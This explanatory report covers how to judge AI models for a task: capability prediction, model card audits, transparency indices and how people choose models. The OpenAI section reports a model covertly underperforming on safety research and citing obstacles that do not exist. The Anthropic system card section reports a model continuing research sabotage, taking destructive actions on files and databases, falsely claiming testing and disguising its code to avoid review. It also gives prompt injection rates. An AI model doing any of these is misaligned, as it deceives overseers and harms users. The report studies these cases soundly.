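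To test the method, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program for each model to predict, from a question's ratings, whether the model would get it right. They measured the predictions by AUROC, which is the probability that the program rated success as more likely on a random question the model got right than on a random question it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does using the model's average benchmark score as the prediction, because that gives every question the same chance of success.

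| What the program had to predict | AUROC | Average gap between predicted and actual success rates |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Questions from tasks it had not seen | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Questions from benchmarks it had not seen | 0.75 | 4 points |

The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. An alternative program, a language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions, did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones.

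The bottom row is the most relevant to the housing charity, whose letters are unlike anything in a benchmark. A score of 0.75 is high enough to help the charity decide which kinds of letter to try first, but too low to show which drafts it can send unread. The decline on new benchmarks was also largest for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Of the 15 models, these are the most similar to today's leading models. Zhou and colleagues mainly blame a shortage of varied and very hard questions, and expect a better set to close the gap. The 2025 results don't show whether they are right.

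The ratings also support the concern that a test's title may not describe what it measures. One set of civil service exam questions was meant to measure logical reasoning, but it also demanded a good deal of almost everything else on the scales. Microsoft, where some of the researchers work, notes in *ADeLe*, its summary of the later *Nature* version, that one model can score above 90% on an easy "reasoning" test and below 15% on a hard one.

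The same summary puts the method's accuracy at about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. But in the 2025 paper, 0.88 is the AUROC for GPT-4o, which is a different measure from accuracy. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have been 71% accurate.

Prunty and colleagues adapted the approach to workplaces. They profiled six AI systems on 18 capabilities and asked 410 employees, from six occupational areas, how much each capability mattered in their work. This division of labour seems sensible, because a caseworker knows what a good letter requires but can't be expected to know what the latest model can do. The drawback is that employees rated how important each capability was, not how difficult their work was, so the score shows how well a system's strengths match a job but not whether the system is good enough to do it. Prunty and colleagues therefore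 suggest using the method to pick tasks for a trial, and compare it to an aptitude test before a probationary period.

They also argue that organisations should care more about whether a model fails predictably than about its average score. The property firm, for example, can accept a model that fails on a fifth of its scans, because everyone can see which contracts are scans. If the same number of errors were spread randomly across all the contracts, the firm would have to check every one.

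### When no test is close enough

There may be no test of the skill needed for the charity's letters in Polish. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) uses mathematical word problems to examine how well scores in some languages predict scores in another. The average difficulty of an untested language was predictable to within 3.2 percentage points, and a particular model's score in that language to within about 6, but these figures are averages, and some predictions missed by much more. Apertus-70B scored 23% in English, where the prediction was 75%, and several large models did much worse than expected in Estonian. Maths problems are also very different from tenancy law. The manager could use such a prediction only to decide whether Polish is worth trying.

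The closest test is usually a trial on the reader's own cases, and the main question is how many to use. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) offers some evidence from a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. The share solved in a random sample of 25 tasks differed from the share solved in all 500 by 7 points on average. The average error was 3.2 points when a program chose the 25 tasks one at a time, based on the results so far, and adjusted for their difficulty. *SkillEval* (2026) describes a related method, which estimates a new model's skills from a small set of answers by using the results of 3,048 other models.

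These shortcuts depend on knowing how other models did on the same questions, and nobody knows that for the property firm's contracts. With a simple random sample of 25 contracts and a true accuracy of 87%, the firm's estimate would typically be off by about five points. A sample of 400 would reduce that to a little over one point. Checking 400 contracts at $10 each would cost $4,000, but the clerk would also correct those contracts along the way. The firm could save some of that money by sampling scans and typed pages separately and stopping once it was clear whether each was above or below 5%.

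### Is it the same product?

A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) finds that both affect how many tasks an agent completes, and that their effects are roughly additive. Separate estimates for models and scaffolds predicted results very well for combinations that the researchers had held back. A software firm shouldn't expect to reproduce a developer's score with its own scaffold, but it can reasonably adjust that score if it knows how its scaffold performed with other models.

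Safeguards can cause a similar mismatch. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the US midterm elections. The nonprofit found that 14% of October's answers about the practicalities of voting were wrong or out of date, including about one in three of Claude's, one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive.

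This objection is fair in principle, because voters use the website or the app, not the developer interface. The nonprofit gave the right kind of answer when it said it had got comparable results through the web interface. If so, the mismatch made little difference. A company that builds a voting helper through the developer interface would also learn more from this test than from a score Anthropic measured with every safeguard switched on.

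A voter's decision hardly depends on who is right. Looking up a registration deadline on an official website takes a couple of minutes, and a wrong date could keep someone from voting. Checking would be worth it at one error in ten, and probably at one in a hundred.

A mismatch can also come from the purpose of the work, which few readers would think to compare. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the tasks as research on making models more capable, and about 10% when it framed them as safety research. Astra didn't disclose that its work was worse. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and cite obstacles that didn't exist, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed this.

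A safety researcher who relied on Astra's general coding scores would therefore have expected too much, even if the programming language, tools and difficulty matched. Results for the older GPT-5.6 Sol would also have been misleading, since that model showed essentially no gap. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with ethical doubts in the model's reasoning, and thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right on many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. It would also have been much easier for the user to deal with.

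A user has little reason to expect such a gap when the task is finding dates in contracts. A landlord who uses a model to draft eviction notices might have more reason to look for one, though OpenAI's experiment covered only research. Either user can check by running the trial with the real instructions, including anything that indicates the purpose, and marking the results against known answers. Asking the model whether it did its best wouldn't be enough.

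### A report on the reader's own task

This decision is much easier when the developer built the model for a single job. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects possible child sexual abuse material in images. The user is an online platform or a child safety organisation that must decide which images to send to a human reviewer, and the closest test in the card is a test of that task. The card also covers intended uses, how to fit the classifier into a larger safety system, and known limitations.

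The card's most important figures show how detection differs between racial groups. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal flagged 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. A platform that knows this can lower the score at which an image goes to a reviewer, which should catch more abuse but also cause more false alarms. It can also avoid relying on the classifier alone. Other makers of such classifiers don't publish model cards, so the platform can't tell whether switching to another one would help.

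Rodriguez and colleagues warmly praise OpenAI for disclosing the gap. They include Margaret Mitchell, who led the original model card proposal, and Camille François of ROOST, an organisation whose free moderation software included the classifier at launch, so the group is not entirely impartial. Still, OpenAI published an embarrassing result that a safety team needs to know.

The platform still has to adjust for its own mix of images. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that the card explains why precision, the share of flagged images that are abusive, can differ greatly between a test set and real traffic. As with the charity's urgent letters, precision depends on how rare the target is. A small platform that planned its reviewers' hours from the test set could have far too few reviewers.

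Early results from other companies help less than they seem to, because they measure different things and can't be ranked against each other. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which shows how often its most confident flags are right. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which shows how much of that material it catches. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban, but that figure also depends on the company's rules for banning people.

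The comparison with OpenAI's previous tool is easier to use. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI tested the new classifier on images uploaded by users and estimated that it would catch about as much abuse as the previous tool with 48% fewer flags. For a platform with similar uploads, that would nearly halve the number of flagged images reviewers have to check. A platform that hosts mainly video can't assume the same reduction, because OpenAI hasn't yet tested the classifier on video.

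## How complete and accurate are published reports?

A report can be incomplete without being inaccurate, and vice versa. Auditors have mostly measured completeness because it is much easier to check. They can see at once whether a model card has a section on limitations, but they would have to test the model to find out whether that section is accurate.

### Cards from before ChatGPT

In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) compared 132 documents with the original model card proposal. Fifty came from Hugging Face (a site for sharing models), 24 from GitHub (a site for sharing code) and 28 from companies. The other 30 described models on GitHub whose developers didn't mention model cards.

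The researchers first tried to rate how well each document covered each topic, but they disagreed too often, so they used 22 yes/no questions instead, such as whether a document mentions uses to avoid. One researcher answered all 22 for every document, mostly without following links to papers, because the team wanted to assess what a user would actually read.

Only four of the 22 kinds of information appeared in more than half of the documents: the type of model, its date or version, its intended uses, and the inputs it was meant for. Uses to avoid appeared in 32%, and any discussion of bias or ethics in 35%. Company cards did best on 11 of the 22. Hugging Face cards did badly on most, although the site labelled every model's description a "model card" and offered lessons in writing one. They held about as much information as the GitHub documents that never mentioned model cards, so the label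 seems to have had little effect.

A report could also get a "yes" for very little information. One language model's developers described it only as Dutch, which doesn't tell a user whether it works on news, tweets or transcripts of speech. Nvidia was much more specific about a program that finds people, bags and faces in images. The company warned that the program may fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects more than 20% hidden, and in the dark. A shop owner with a dim stockroom would know from this that the program might not work there.

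Bhat and colleagues concluded that developers treat documentation as an afterthought, and built a tool called DocML to prompt them earlier. It adds a panel to the notebook software in which data scientists write their code. The panel lists the sections of a model card, so the developer can see which are empty while working on the model. Clicking on a section creates a place to write it, and the developer can export the finished card. In a lab study with 16 participants, data scientists who had the tool thought more deliberately about the model's context and ethical problems. This result is encouraging, but the participants were not working under the pressure of a product deadline.

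*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covered far more cards with a cruder method, a keyword search by a program to identify which sections each card had. On 1 October 2022, Hugging Face hosted 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (about 43%) had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
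|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Popular models had more complete model cards in this study. Bhat and colleagues found no such difference, probably because they compared the top hundred models with the next few hundred, which were also popular.

Only 27.2% of the limitations sections discussed limits of the model itself, which works out at fewer than one in twenty of all cards. The true figure could be higher, because the keyword search may have missed warnings under unusual headings. Other limitations sections contained disclaimers, such as "not intended for production", or discussed gaps in the data. Developers who reported test results tended to give one average for the whole test, which would have led the property firm to miss out on its cheapest policy.

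Model-building tools automatically generated the text of 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact. Software can therefore supply some of the information that people leave out. It works best for things a computer can measure as it runs, such as energy use. A tool can't easily predict that a model trained on news articles will struggle with eviction letters.

### What the largest developers disclose

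Both of these audits mostly cover small, free models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual study by researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers the companies behind the best-known commercial models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth a point each. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six with help from an AI agent that searched for public documents. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then object or supply more information, and scores rose by nearly ten points on average.

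The average score was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Part of the fall may be because the test became harder. Only nine indicators stayed the same from the previous edition and 55 were new, and companies no longer earned credit for describing a language model as capable of "text generation". But some companies also disclosed less. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it didn't. The number of companies willing to submit a report also halved, from 14 to 7.

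Companies were most secretive about their training data. On average they earned 15% of the points for describing its size, languages and subjects, and for letting outsiders examine or recreate it. They earned 25% for information about how people use their models and 26% for information about computing power. The scores imply that at most two of the 13 companies, IBM and possibly Writer, disclosed the mix of languages in their training data. The charity manager who couldn't find out how much Polish a model had learned from would have had the same problem with almost all of these companies.

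Companies were much more forthcoming about what their models can do, and 12 of the 13 published capability test results when they released the model. But only AI21 Labs and IBM supplied the code and prompts that a buyer or other outsider would need to check the results by repeating the tests. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Companies that let anyone download their models' parameters weren't always open about other things. Among them, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain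 little from a high one. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than those that didn't.

Companies that wrote their own reports also scored higher, but their ordinary model cards aren't necessarily better. A company can use its submission to the Index, which a caseworker is unlikely to read, to publish facts that appear nowhere else.

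### Ninety-seven names for one section

Even when the information exists, a reader may not find it. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documents for five leading models and 100 Hugging Face cards, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of these names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight. Someone comparing three models may therefore have to read all three cards in full to confirm that a warning is absent.

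Mamirov and colleagues automatically scored the documentation of 50 models. For each topic, a program searched the web for anything the developer had published, and three language models voted on whether the coverage was detailed, superficial or absent. The scoring cost less than three dollars in total. Safety tests and severe risks account for 45% of the possible score, while uses to avoid account for only 3%.

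Each of the 50 models could earn four points for information on hallucinations, or made-up facts, but together they lost 124 of the 200 available points. That is a serious gap for almost any user, since a manager deciding how carefully to check a draft first needs to know how often the model hallucinates.

xAI came out near the top of this ranking, with about 80%, in the same month that Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100. Both results could be fair. Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3, xAI's main model in May 2025, while Mamirov and colleagues included the later Grok 4.1. The Index also gives 34 points for data, computing power and other ingredients of training, on which xAI scored almost nothing, and the Atlas gives these much less weight. A high transparency score therefore means little until the reader knows which questions the auditors asked. For the same reason, it would be a mistake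 to conclude that cards improved because uses to avoid appeared in 32% of the documents in the 2023 audit and in about 60% of the Hugging Face cards in the Atlas. The samples and the methods were both different.

### Late and missing reports

Companies publish results on risk later than results on capability, if at all. In the 2025 Index, only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested a model's risks before release and published the results at release, while 12 did so for capabilities. A customer who chose a model in its first week would usually have seen results on its capabilities but not on its risks.

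The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, compared what eight companies published about tests for dangerous abilities. For DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, it found no mention of tests for cyberattacks, automated AI research or scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate). Meta said it had tested whether Llama 4 could help people build weapons, but didn't explain its method. The Grok 4 card the institute links to is dated 20 August 2025, about six weeks after xAI released the model.

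These gaps matter more to some readers than to others. The lack of a published test of Qwen3-Max's skill at cyberattacks would matter little to the housing charity but a lot to a government deciding whether the model is safe to release.

### One system card under scrutiny

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic published a 319-page system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian institute, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises their findings. They assessed the documentation and didn't test the models.

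They found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the best benchmark results, because these depended on Anthropic's own test software, very large amounts of computing power or settings that customers can't select. They found similar problems at OpenAI and Google. Anthropic had also stopped disclosing some details about contamination (test questions that had ended up in the training data), though it still disclosed more about this than OpenAI or Google did.

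Simula's more serious charge is that Anthropic reported ways the model had become less safe "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The card supports Simula's three examples to different degrees.

Simula's best example is prompt injection, which attacks a model through hidden instructions. Anthropic calls the Mythos models its "most resilient" against such attacks and Fable 5 its most robust generally available model. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded in Anthropic's own tests. All three models used extended thinking, meaning they could reason before answering.

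| Setting | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, with safeguards | 0.41% | 0% | 2.09% |
| Operating a computer, with safeguards | 0.46% | 0.32% | 5.11% |
| Web browsing, with the safeguards in use at launch | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Web browsing, with updated safeguards | 0% | 0% | 0.08% |

Mythos 5 also had the best result so far on an outside benchmark. But Opus 4.8 was also generally available, and when browsing the web it let through about a thirteenth as many attacks as Mythos 5 with the safeguards in use at launch. A charity that wanted a model to look things up online would have been safer with Opus 4.8 until Anthropic introduced the new safeguards. Anthropic published all the figures needed to work this out, but they appear six pages after the reassuring sentence.

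Simula's second example is that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. This summary makes the result sound much worse than it was, because it leaves out the test conditions. The UK AI Security Institute found rates of 14% for Mythos 5 and 2% for Mythos Preview when it started each model partway through a task in which the model had apparently already begun to sabotage the research, to see whether it would carry on. When the institute gave Mythos 5 ordinary research tasks, it never compromised them. The institute still considered the increase noteworthy, because a model might begin to misbehave by some other route and then continue.

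The third example is that the model got worse at handling conversations about self-harm. The criticism that Anthropic disclosed this quietly seems unfair, since its summary at the front of the card mentions "some regressions". Anthropic adds that giving the model new instructions on its own website largely solved the problem, though that may not help a firm whose counselling app lacks them.

Readers who saw only the launch announcement would have learned less. There, Anthropic described Mythos 5's misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. In the card, Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 took destructive actions, such as deleting files or changing a live database, more often than Opus 4.8 did. Anthropic had chosen coding sessions in which a Claude model had already gone wrong, and such behaviour was rare overall, but a software firm deciding what access to give the model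 would want to know about the difference.

Simula also objects to a hidden safeguard. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had disclosed, in one paragraph of the card, that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help with building advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers protested within hours, and the company reversed the policy the next day. A spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff", and apologised. Since then, the model's safeguards have openly passed such requests to an Opus model and, in Anthropic's apps, notified the user.

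That apology was a response to the public protest; Simula's analysis came later. The episode shows why system cards are useful, though it also counts against this one. The hidden safeguard would have ruined any comparison in which an AI engineer tested Fable 5 on such work, and outsiders learned of it only because Anthropic had disclosed it. But it took many experts to find the paragraph. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, is by someone who regularly reads the system card for each new leading model but admits to skipping parts of this one.

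Cards also contain mistakes. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected figures labeled with the wrong configuration of the model. It also changed the effort setting reported as best in a test of running a business from "max" to "high". A customer who relied on the first version could have paid for extra effort and got a worse result. In April, Anthropic had removed a quotation from the Mythos Preview card after discovering that a different model had written it. Corrections like these are a good sign, since a company that never issues any probably still makes mistakes. They're also a reason to check the changelog before relying on a saved copy.

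A report can also go out of date even if it was accurate when published. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it was more uncertain about the risks after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Readers of the earlier June card couldn't have known about those incidents.

### Why developers leave things out

Some omissions protect the company. Details of training data may help competitors and copyright owners who are suing the company. Anthropic settled one such lawsuit for $1.5 billion. Yet IBM earned every point for describing how it built its model, so secrecy is at least partly a choice. Leading companies may have more to lose by disclosing these details, and Wan and colleagues found the least information about the models that probably took the most computing power to train.

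Developers also have good reason to choose favourable tests and comparisons, even if they never publish a false number. High benchmark scores help sell a model, while a published weakness may discourage customers and later be cited in a lawsuit. These incentives would also explain why so many companies publish information about risks late when they publish capability results on time.

Lack of time is another reason reports fall short. Mamirov and colleagues point out that good documentation takes the time of engineers, safety researchers and communications staff, who normally work separately, and that companies in a hurry put the product first. A small model can be documented quickly. For an experiment on downloads, Liang and colleagues had an expert write cards for 42 models, and each card took about 40 minutes. A system card takes much longer. Anthropic's alignment assessment alone drew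 on more than a hundred hours of expert time.

Sometimes the writer doesn't know what to say. In Hugging Face's research, users found the sections on limitations and uses the hardest to write. A developer who shares a Dutch language model can describe how it was trained, but may not know whether the next user will sort tweets or summarise court judgments with it. There are also several competing templates, written for different readers.

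Developers can reasonably defend some gaps. Exact accounts of how testers defeated a safeguard, or of which steps in making a weapon a model could explain, might help people who want to do harm. But this argument has limits. Wan and colleagues think companies can describe how they protect a model from theft with little or no loss of security. Anthropic and Google both do so, though they cite security as a reason to withhold other information.

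The fullest reports also include much that the company could probably have left out. In the June card, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 claimed to have tested a piece of work end to end when it hadn't, and tried to pass off its own code as a person's to avoid a second review. A manager could learn more from those two incidents than from a page of benchmark scores. Simula could count the model's regressions only because Anthropic had published them. If critics go through the most candid cards line by line while other companies publish almost nothing, a company's lawyers have reason to advise publishing less. Disclosure laws may change that incentive, but a fair critic should also compare what a company admits with what its competitors leave out.

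### Which gaps matter for judging a task

The audits treat many kinds of missing information as equally bad, but a user with a specific task in mind can ignore much of it.

| Missing information | Use in judging a task | Other people who need it |
|---|---|---|
| Results for different kinds of input | High: the average may hide the cases that matter | People in groups for whom the model works badly |
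| Uses to avoid, and known weaknesses | High: shows what to check or not to attempt | Regulators, people harmed by misuse |
| Overlap between test questions and training data | High if the reader relies on published scores | Researchers who compare models |
| Test prompts and settings | High: shows whether the test resembles the task | Outside auditors |
| Languages in the training data | Some: a hint about which languages to try | Speakers of neglected languages |
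| Tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks | Low for ordinary work | Governments, the public |
| Energy, cost and computing power of training | Almost none | Environmental researchers, investors, regulators |
| Sources of data and pay of data workers | Almost none | Copyright owners, the workers |

By a rough count, only about 20 of the Index's 100 indicators would help a buyer judge whether to trust a model with a task. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for the ingredients of training, which lowered their totals, but a buyer needs few of those facts. The score of a company like Anthropic may therefore make its reports seem less useful to the charity than they are. But a company could also earn a very good score without reporting how its model does on scanned pages or letters in Polish.

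Readers can fill some of the important gaps by testing a model themselves. If the property firm tries a model on 400 of its own contracts, it no longer needs to know whether the developer's test questions had leaked into the training data. A trial is much worse at revealing rare or hostile events, since 400 ordinary contracts probably won't include one with hidden instructions. It also can't show whether the developer will replace the model next month. The firm depends on what the developer chooses to publish about these risks.

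## Do people consult model reports when they choose or use a model?

A report can only help if someone reads it or hears about it from someone who has. A researcher who wants to know whether managers like the one at the housing charity use model reports could ask them what they would like to know about a model. Most would name something sensible, since it is easy to say that one cares about limitations. Their answers would help someone design a report, but they would be weak evidence that anyone will open it. Asking how they chose their last model is better because it concerns a real decision, though people forget and may give a more respectable reason than the true one.

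People also leave traces, such as downloads and forum questions, which show what they did but seldom why. Finally, the researcher could run an experiment that gives a report to some managers and not to others and compares what they do, since only this kind of study can show that the report changed anything.

Researchers have tried all four methods, but mostly with people who build software or study it.

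### What people say they want

Hugging Face's *User Studies* describes the company's survey of eight people for its 2022 guidebook on model cards. They were two machine learning engineers, a developer advocate, a lawyer working on technology and regulation, a policy manager who also did AI research, a "monetization lead", an executive assistant and a research intern. When asked what they most needed to know about a model, three named its task or subject area, two named the training data or procedure, and two wanted instructions with code. Respondents also mentioned bias, limitations and the licence.

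The respondents also ranked the sections of a card by which they would look at first. The section on bias, risks and limitations came second, which suggests that readers want to know where a model fails. But the ranking was close to the order in which the survey listed the sections, so that order may have partly influenced it. Hugging Face could have avoided this by shuffling the sections for each person.

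The comments in Hugging Face's *Appendix* show that it would be hard to please all eight respondents. One wanted cards to be exhaustive, "the more info the better", while another valued "conciseness and accessibility". A third complained that cards hold information for researchers, engineers and everyone else at once, which makes them hard to explore with a particular use in mind. When Hugging Face showed the group two interactive cards, most found the more elaborate one overwhelming.

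Model users cared a lot about licences, specifically whether they could legally use a model for a particular task. They can learn this from one line of a model card, but they can rarely tell from the card whether the model is good enough.

Models without cards accounted for almost a tenth of the downloads that Liang and colleagues counted in 2022, so the respondent who thought that "nobody will use your model" if you don't write a card was exaggerating.

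### How researchers say they choose

In a more recent study, *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, most of them PhD students, about choosing language models. The interviews focused on leaderboards, which rank models by benchmark scores or by people's votes. But Sadeghi and colleagues also asked participants to describe the last time they had chosen a model for a project, so anyone who relied on model cards could have mentioned them.

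Seven of the eight participants chose models mainly on recommendations from people they knew or trusted. One estimated that such recommendations accounted for 90% of their usage. Another had picked ChatGPT because it was the first model to catch on in the lab. Participants then tried the model on their own examples, and if it was good enough they tended to keep using it in later projects. One researcher read a provider's technical documentation before choosing a model to analyse video, which was the closest anyone came to consulting a model report.

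Participants trusted their peers most, then independent testers, then the companies that make the models. Those companies write most model reports, so even a careful, accurate report may influence users less than a colleague's remark.

Participants distrusted leaderboards too. Seven knew that companies can tune a model to do well on a fixed benchmark. One mentioned Llama 4. Meta had tested many private versions of it on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by votes, and then entered one that differed substantially from the model it released. Participants still used rankings as "weak priors", or rough initial guesses, to narrow down which models to try.

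This seems quite reasonable, though Sadeghi and colleagues call it a paradox. If the best model for a task is nearly always in the top ten, it hardly matters that the ten are in the wrong order, as long as the researcher tests several of them. The three participants who worked on language processing had another reason to consult the rankings. Reviewers expected their papers to include comparisons with the leading models, so these participants had to know which models those were, whether or not they believed the scores. Participants in other fields didn't feel this pressure.

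The study's stronger claims should be read with caution. Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that all eight participants distrusted rankings but used them anyway, yet five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. All eight also preferred leaderboards based on votes to those based on fixed tests, but the interviewer had shown them examples of both, so some probably formed that opinion during the interview. The counts are also inconsistent, with seven participants relying on their own trials according to the text but only four according to a chart.

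Report writers can still learn from what participants wanted from leaderboards. Seven wanted prices, and five wanted separate scores for different tasks. One had no idea what it meant for a model to score 68% or 72% on MMLU, a widely used benchmark. A page of such scores would not help that participant, even if they were reported honestly.

### Reasons that researchers give in print

Researchers who use language models often explain in their papers why they chose those models. These explanations are a little better as evidence than interview recollections because they concern a specific project. Five recent software engineering papers give a range of reasons, but they are too few to show how common each reason is.

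Some researchers needed only price or rank to choose a model. *Code Red!* (2025) excluded any model that cost more than $1.60 per million tokens. *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026) used the top ten models on LMArena, a leaderboard based on votes, except for one that OpenAI had withdrawn. Choosing from the top ten is easy to justify to a reviewer, but votes on general conversation are a poor guide to how well a model explains robot software.

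*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) had better evidence for choosing models to judge which papers belong in a literature review. An earlier study had tested several models on that task, and the paper used all of them except two that had done badly.

Researchers sometimes need facts that a model card would normally contain when they choose a model. *Leveraging Language Models to Discover Evidence-Based Actions for OSS Sustainability* (2026) needed models that could run on the researchers' own server, to keep documents private, and take in at least 32,000 tokens at once. The researchers may well have looked these facts up in a card without thinking it worth mentioning. If so, interviews and surveys will underestimate how often people consult cards, because people don't think of looking up one number as reading a report.

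Missing information can also force people to guess. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) needed models that could assess text in several languages, but found no detailed information about their training data. It assumed that models of that size must have been trained on at least some text in each language. The charity manager could make the same assumption about Polish and would probably be right, but that wouldn't show that the model writes Polish well.

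### What companies say

*The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,048 people who build with AI. Yaron, a partner at the investment firm Amplify, asked them for their three most important considerations in choosing a model. Quality came first, and cost tied for second with the ability to act as an agent, for instance by using software tools. Only one respondent in five named reliability, and only 5% named whether a model's parameters were public. Yaron suspects that most models people consider are now reliable enough that reliability doesn't decide the choice.

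Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 senior executives at very large companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*. Sixty-five per cent preferred to buy AI products from established suppliers when they could, citing trust, easier purchasing and integration with their existing systems. Many companies were still using older OpenAI models they had adopted early, which continued to "work well enough". Wang and colleagues work for a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. They acknowledge that their sample wasn't random and may over-represent companies that are ahead in adopting AI.

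Neither summary names documentation as a leading reason for choosing a model, but this is poor evidence that companies don't read model reports. An engineer who chose a model for its quality might have learned about it from a system card, a leaderboard, a friend or their own testing, and would answer "quality" in every case. To find out whether people read the reports, a survey would have to ask where they got their information.

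Yaron's results on testing suggest that these engineers decide which model suits which job largely by trying them. The most common way to evaluate a model's work was informal "vibe" review, which means looking at some outputs and forming an impression. 87% of teams used more than one model, and the most popular way to divide the work was by type of task. Trying models out is sensible when mistakes are easy to see. It works much less well for the charity, because a letter with the wrong deadline can otherwise look fine.

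A company that buys from Microsoft because it already uses Microsoft's software is relying on an established supplier's reputation and its own past experience, and may choose a model without consulting the model card. Someone in its legal or security department may still read the card before the company signs the contract, but an executive answering a survey wouldn't necessarily know.

Many workers never go through a purchasing process. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports that 36% of people who had used AI in the past week had used it to help with work, but only about 18% said their job provided access to a chatbot, and another 18% weren't sure. A caseworker who pastes a letter into a free chatbot has in a sense chosen a model, but probably hasn't compared it with any others.

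People inside the companies that build AI can also ask whoever made the model. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, reviewed earlier studies for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. They found that many AI practitioners look at documentation only briefly before seeking answers in meetings, and that user interface designers often prefer to talk to the data scientists directly. A short report can be useful to these people if it helps them ask better questions. The charity manager can't arrange a meeting with Anthropic's engineers, so the same report would leave the manager with unanswered questions.

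### What users ask about models

Hugging Face users can post questions on a model's page. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2025), in *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards*, collected 11,278 discussions containing such questions, posted between May 2022 and January 2024. They found 419 separate questions in a random sample of these discussions and checked each against the standard model card. A complete card would have answered 178 of them, or 42.5%.

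| Subject of the question | Questions | Share of all 419 |
|---|---|---|
| Model details, such as training, licence and type | 88 | 21% |
| Intended uses and uses to avoid | 38 | 9% |
| Training data | 27 | 6% |
| Test results, test data and metrics | 25 | 6% |
| Not covered by the standard card | 241 | 58% |

Few people were asking how far to trust a model. Only 25 of the 178 questions concerned a model's test results or how the developer obtained them, and only three asked which model would suit the user's needs. None concerned ethical considerations or the factors that might change a model's performance, though Mitchell and colleagues gave each its own section. The most common subject outside the standard card was how to use the model, with 82 questions about tasks such as loading it or wording a prompt. Another 41 were about particular errors, and 19 about memory or hardware.

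Users may still care about accuracy. Most people who post on a model's page have probably already decided to try it, and they ask about whatever is stopping them. Someone who reads the limitations section and leaves has no reason to post, and neither does someone who finds an answer in the card. The sample therefore over-represents people who didn't find what they needed in the card.

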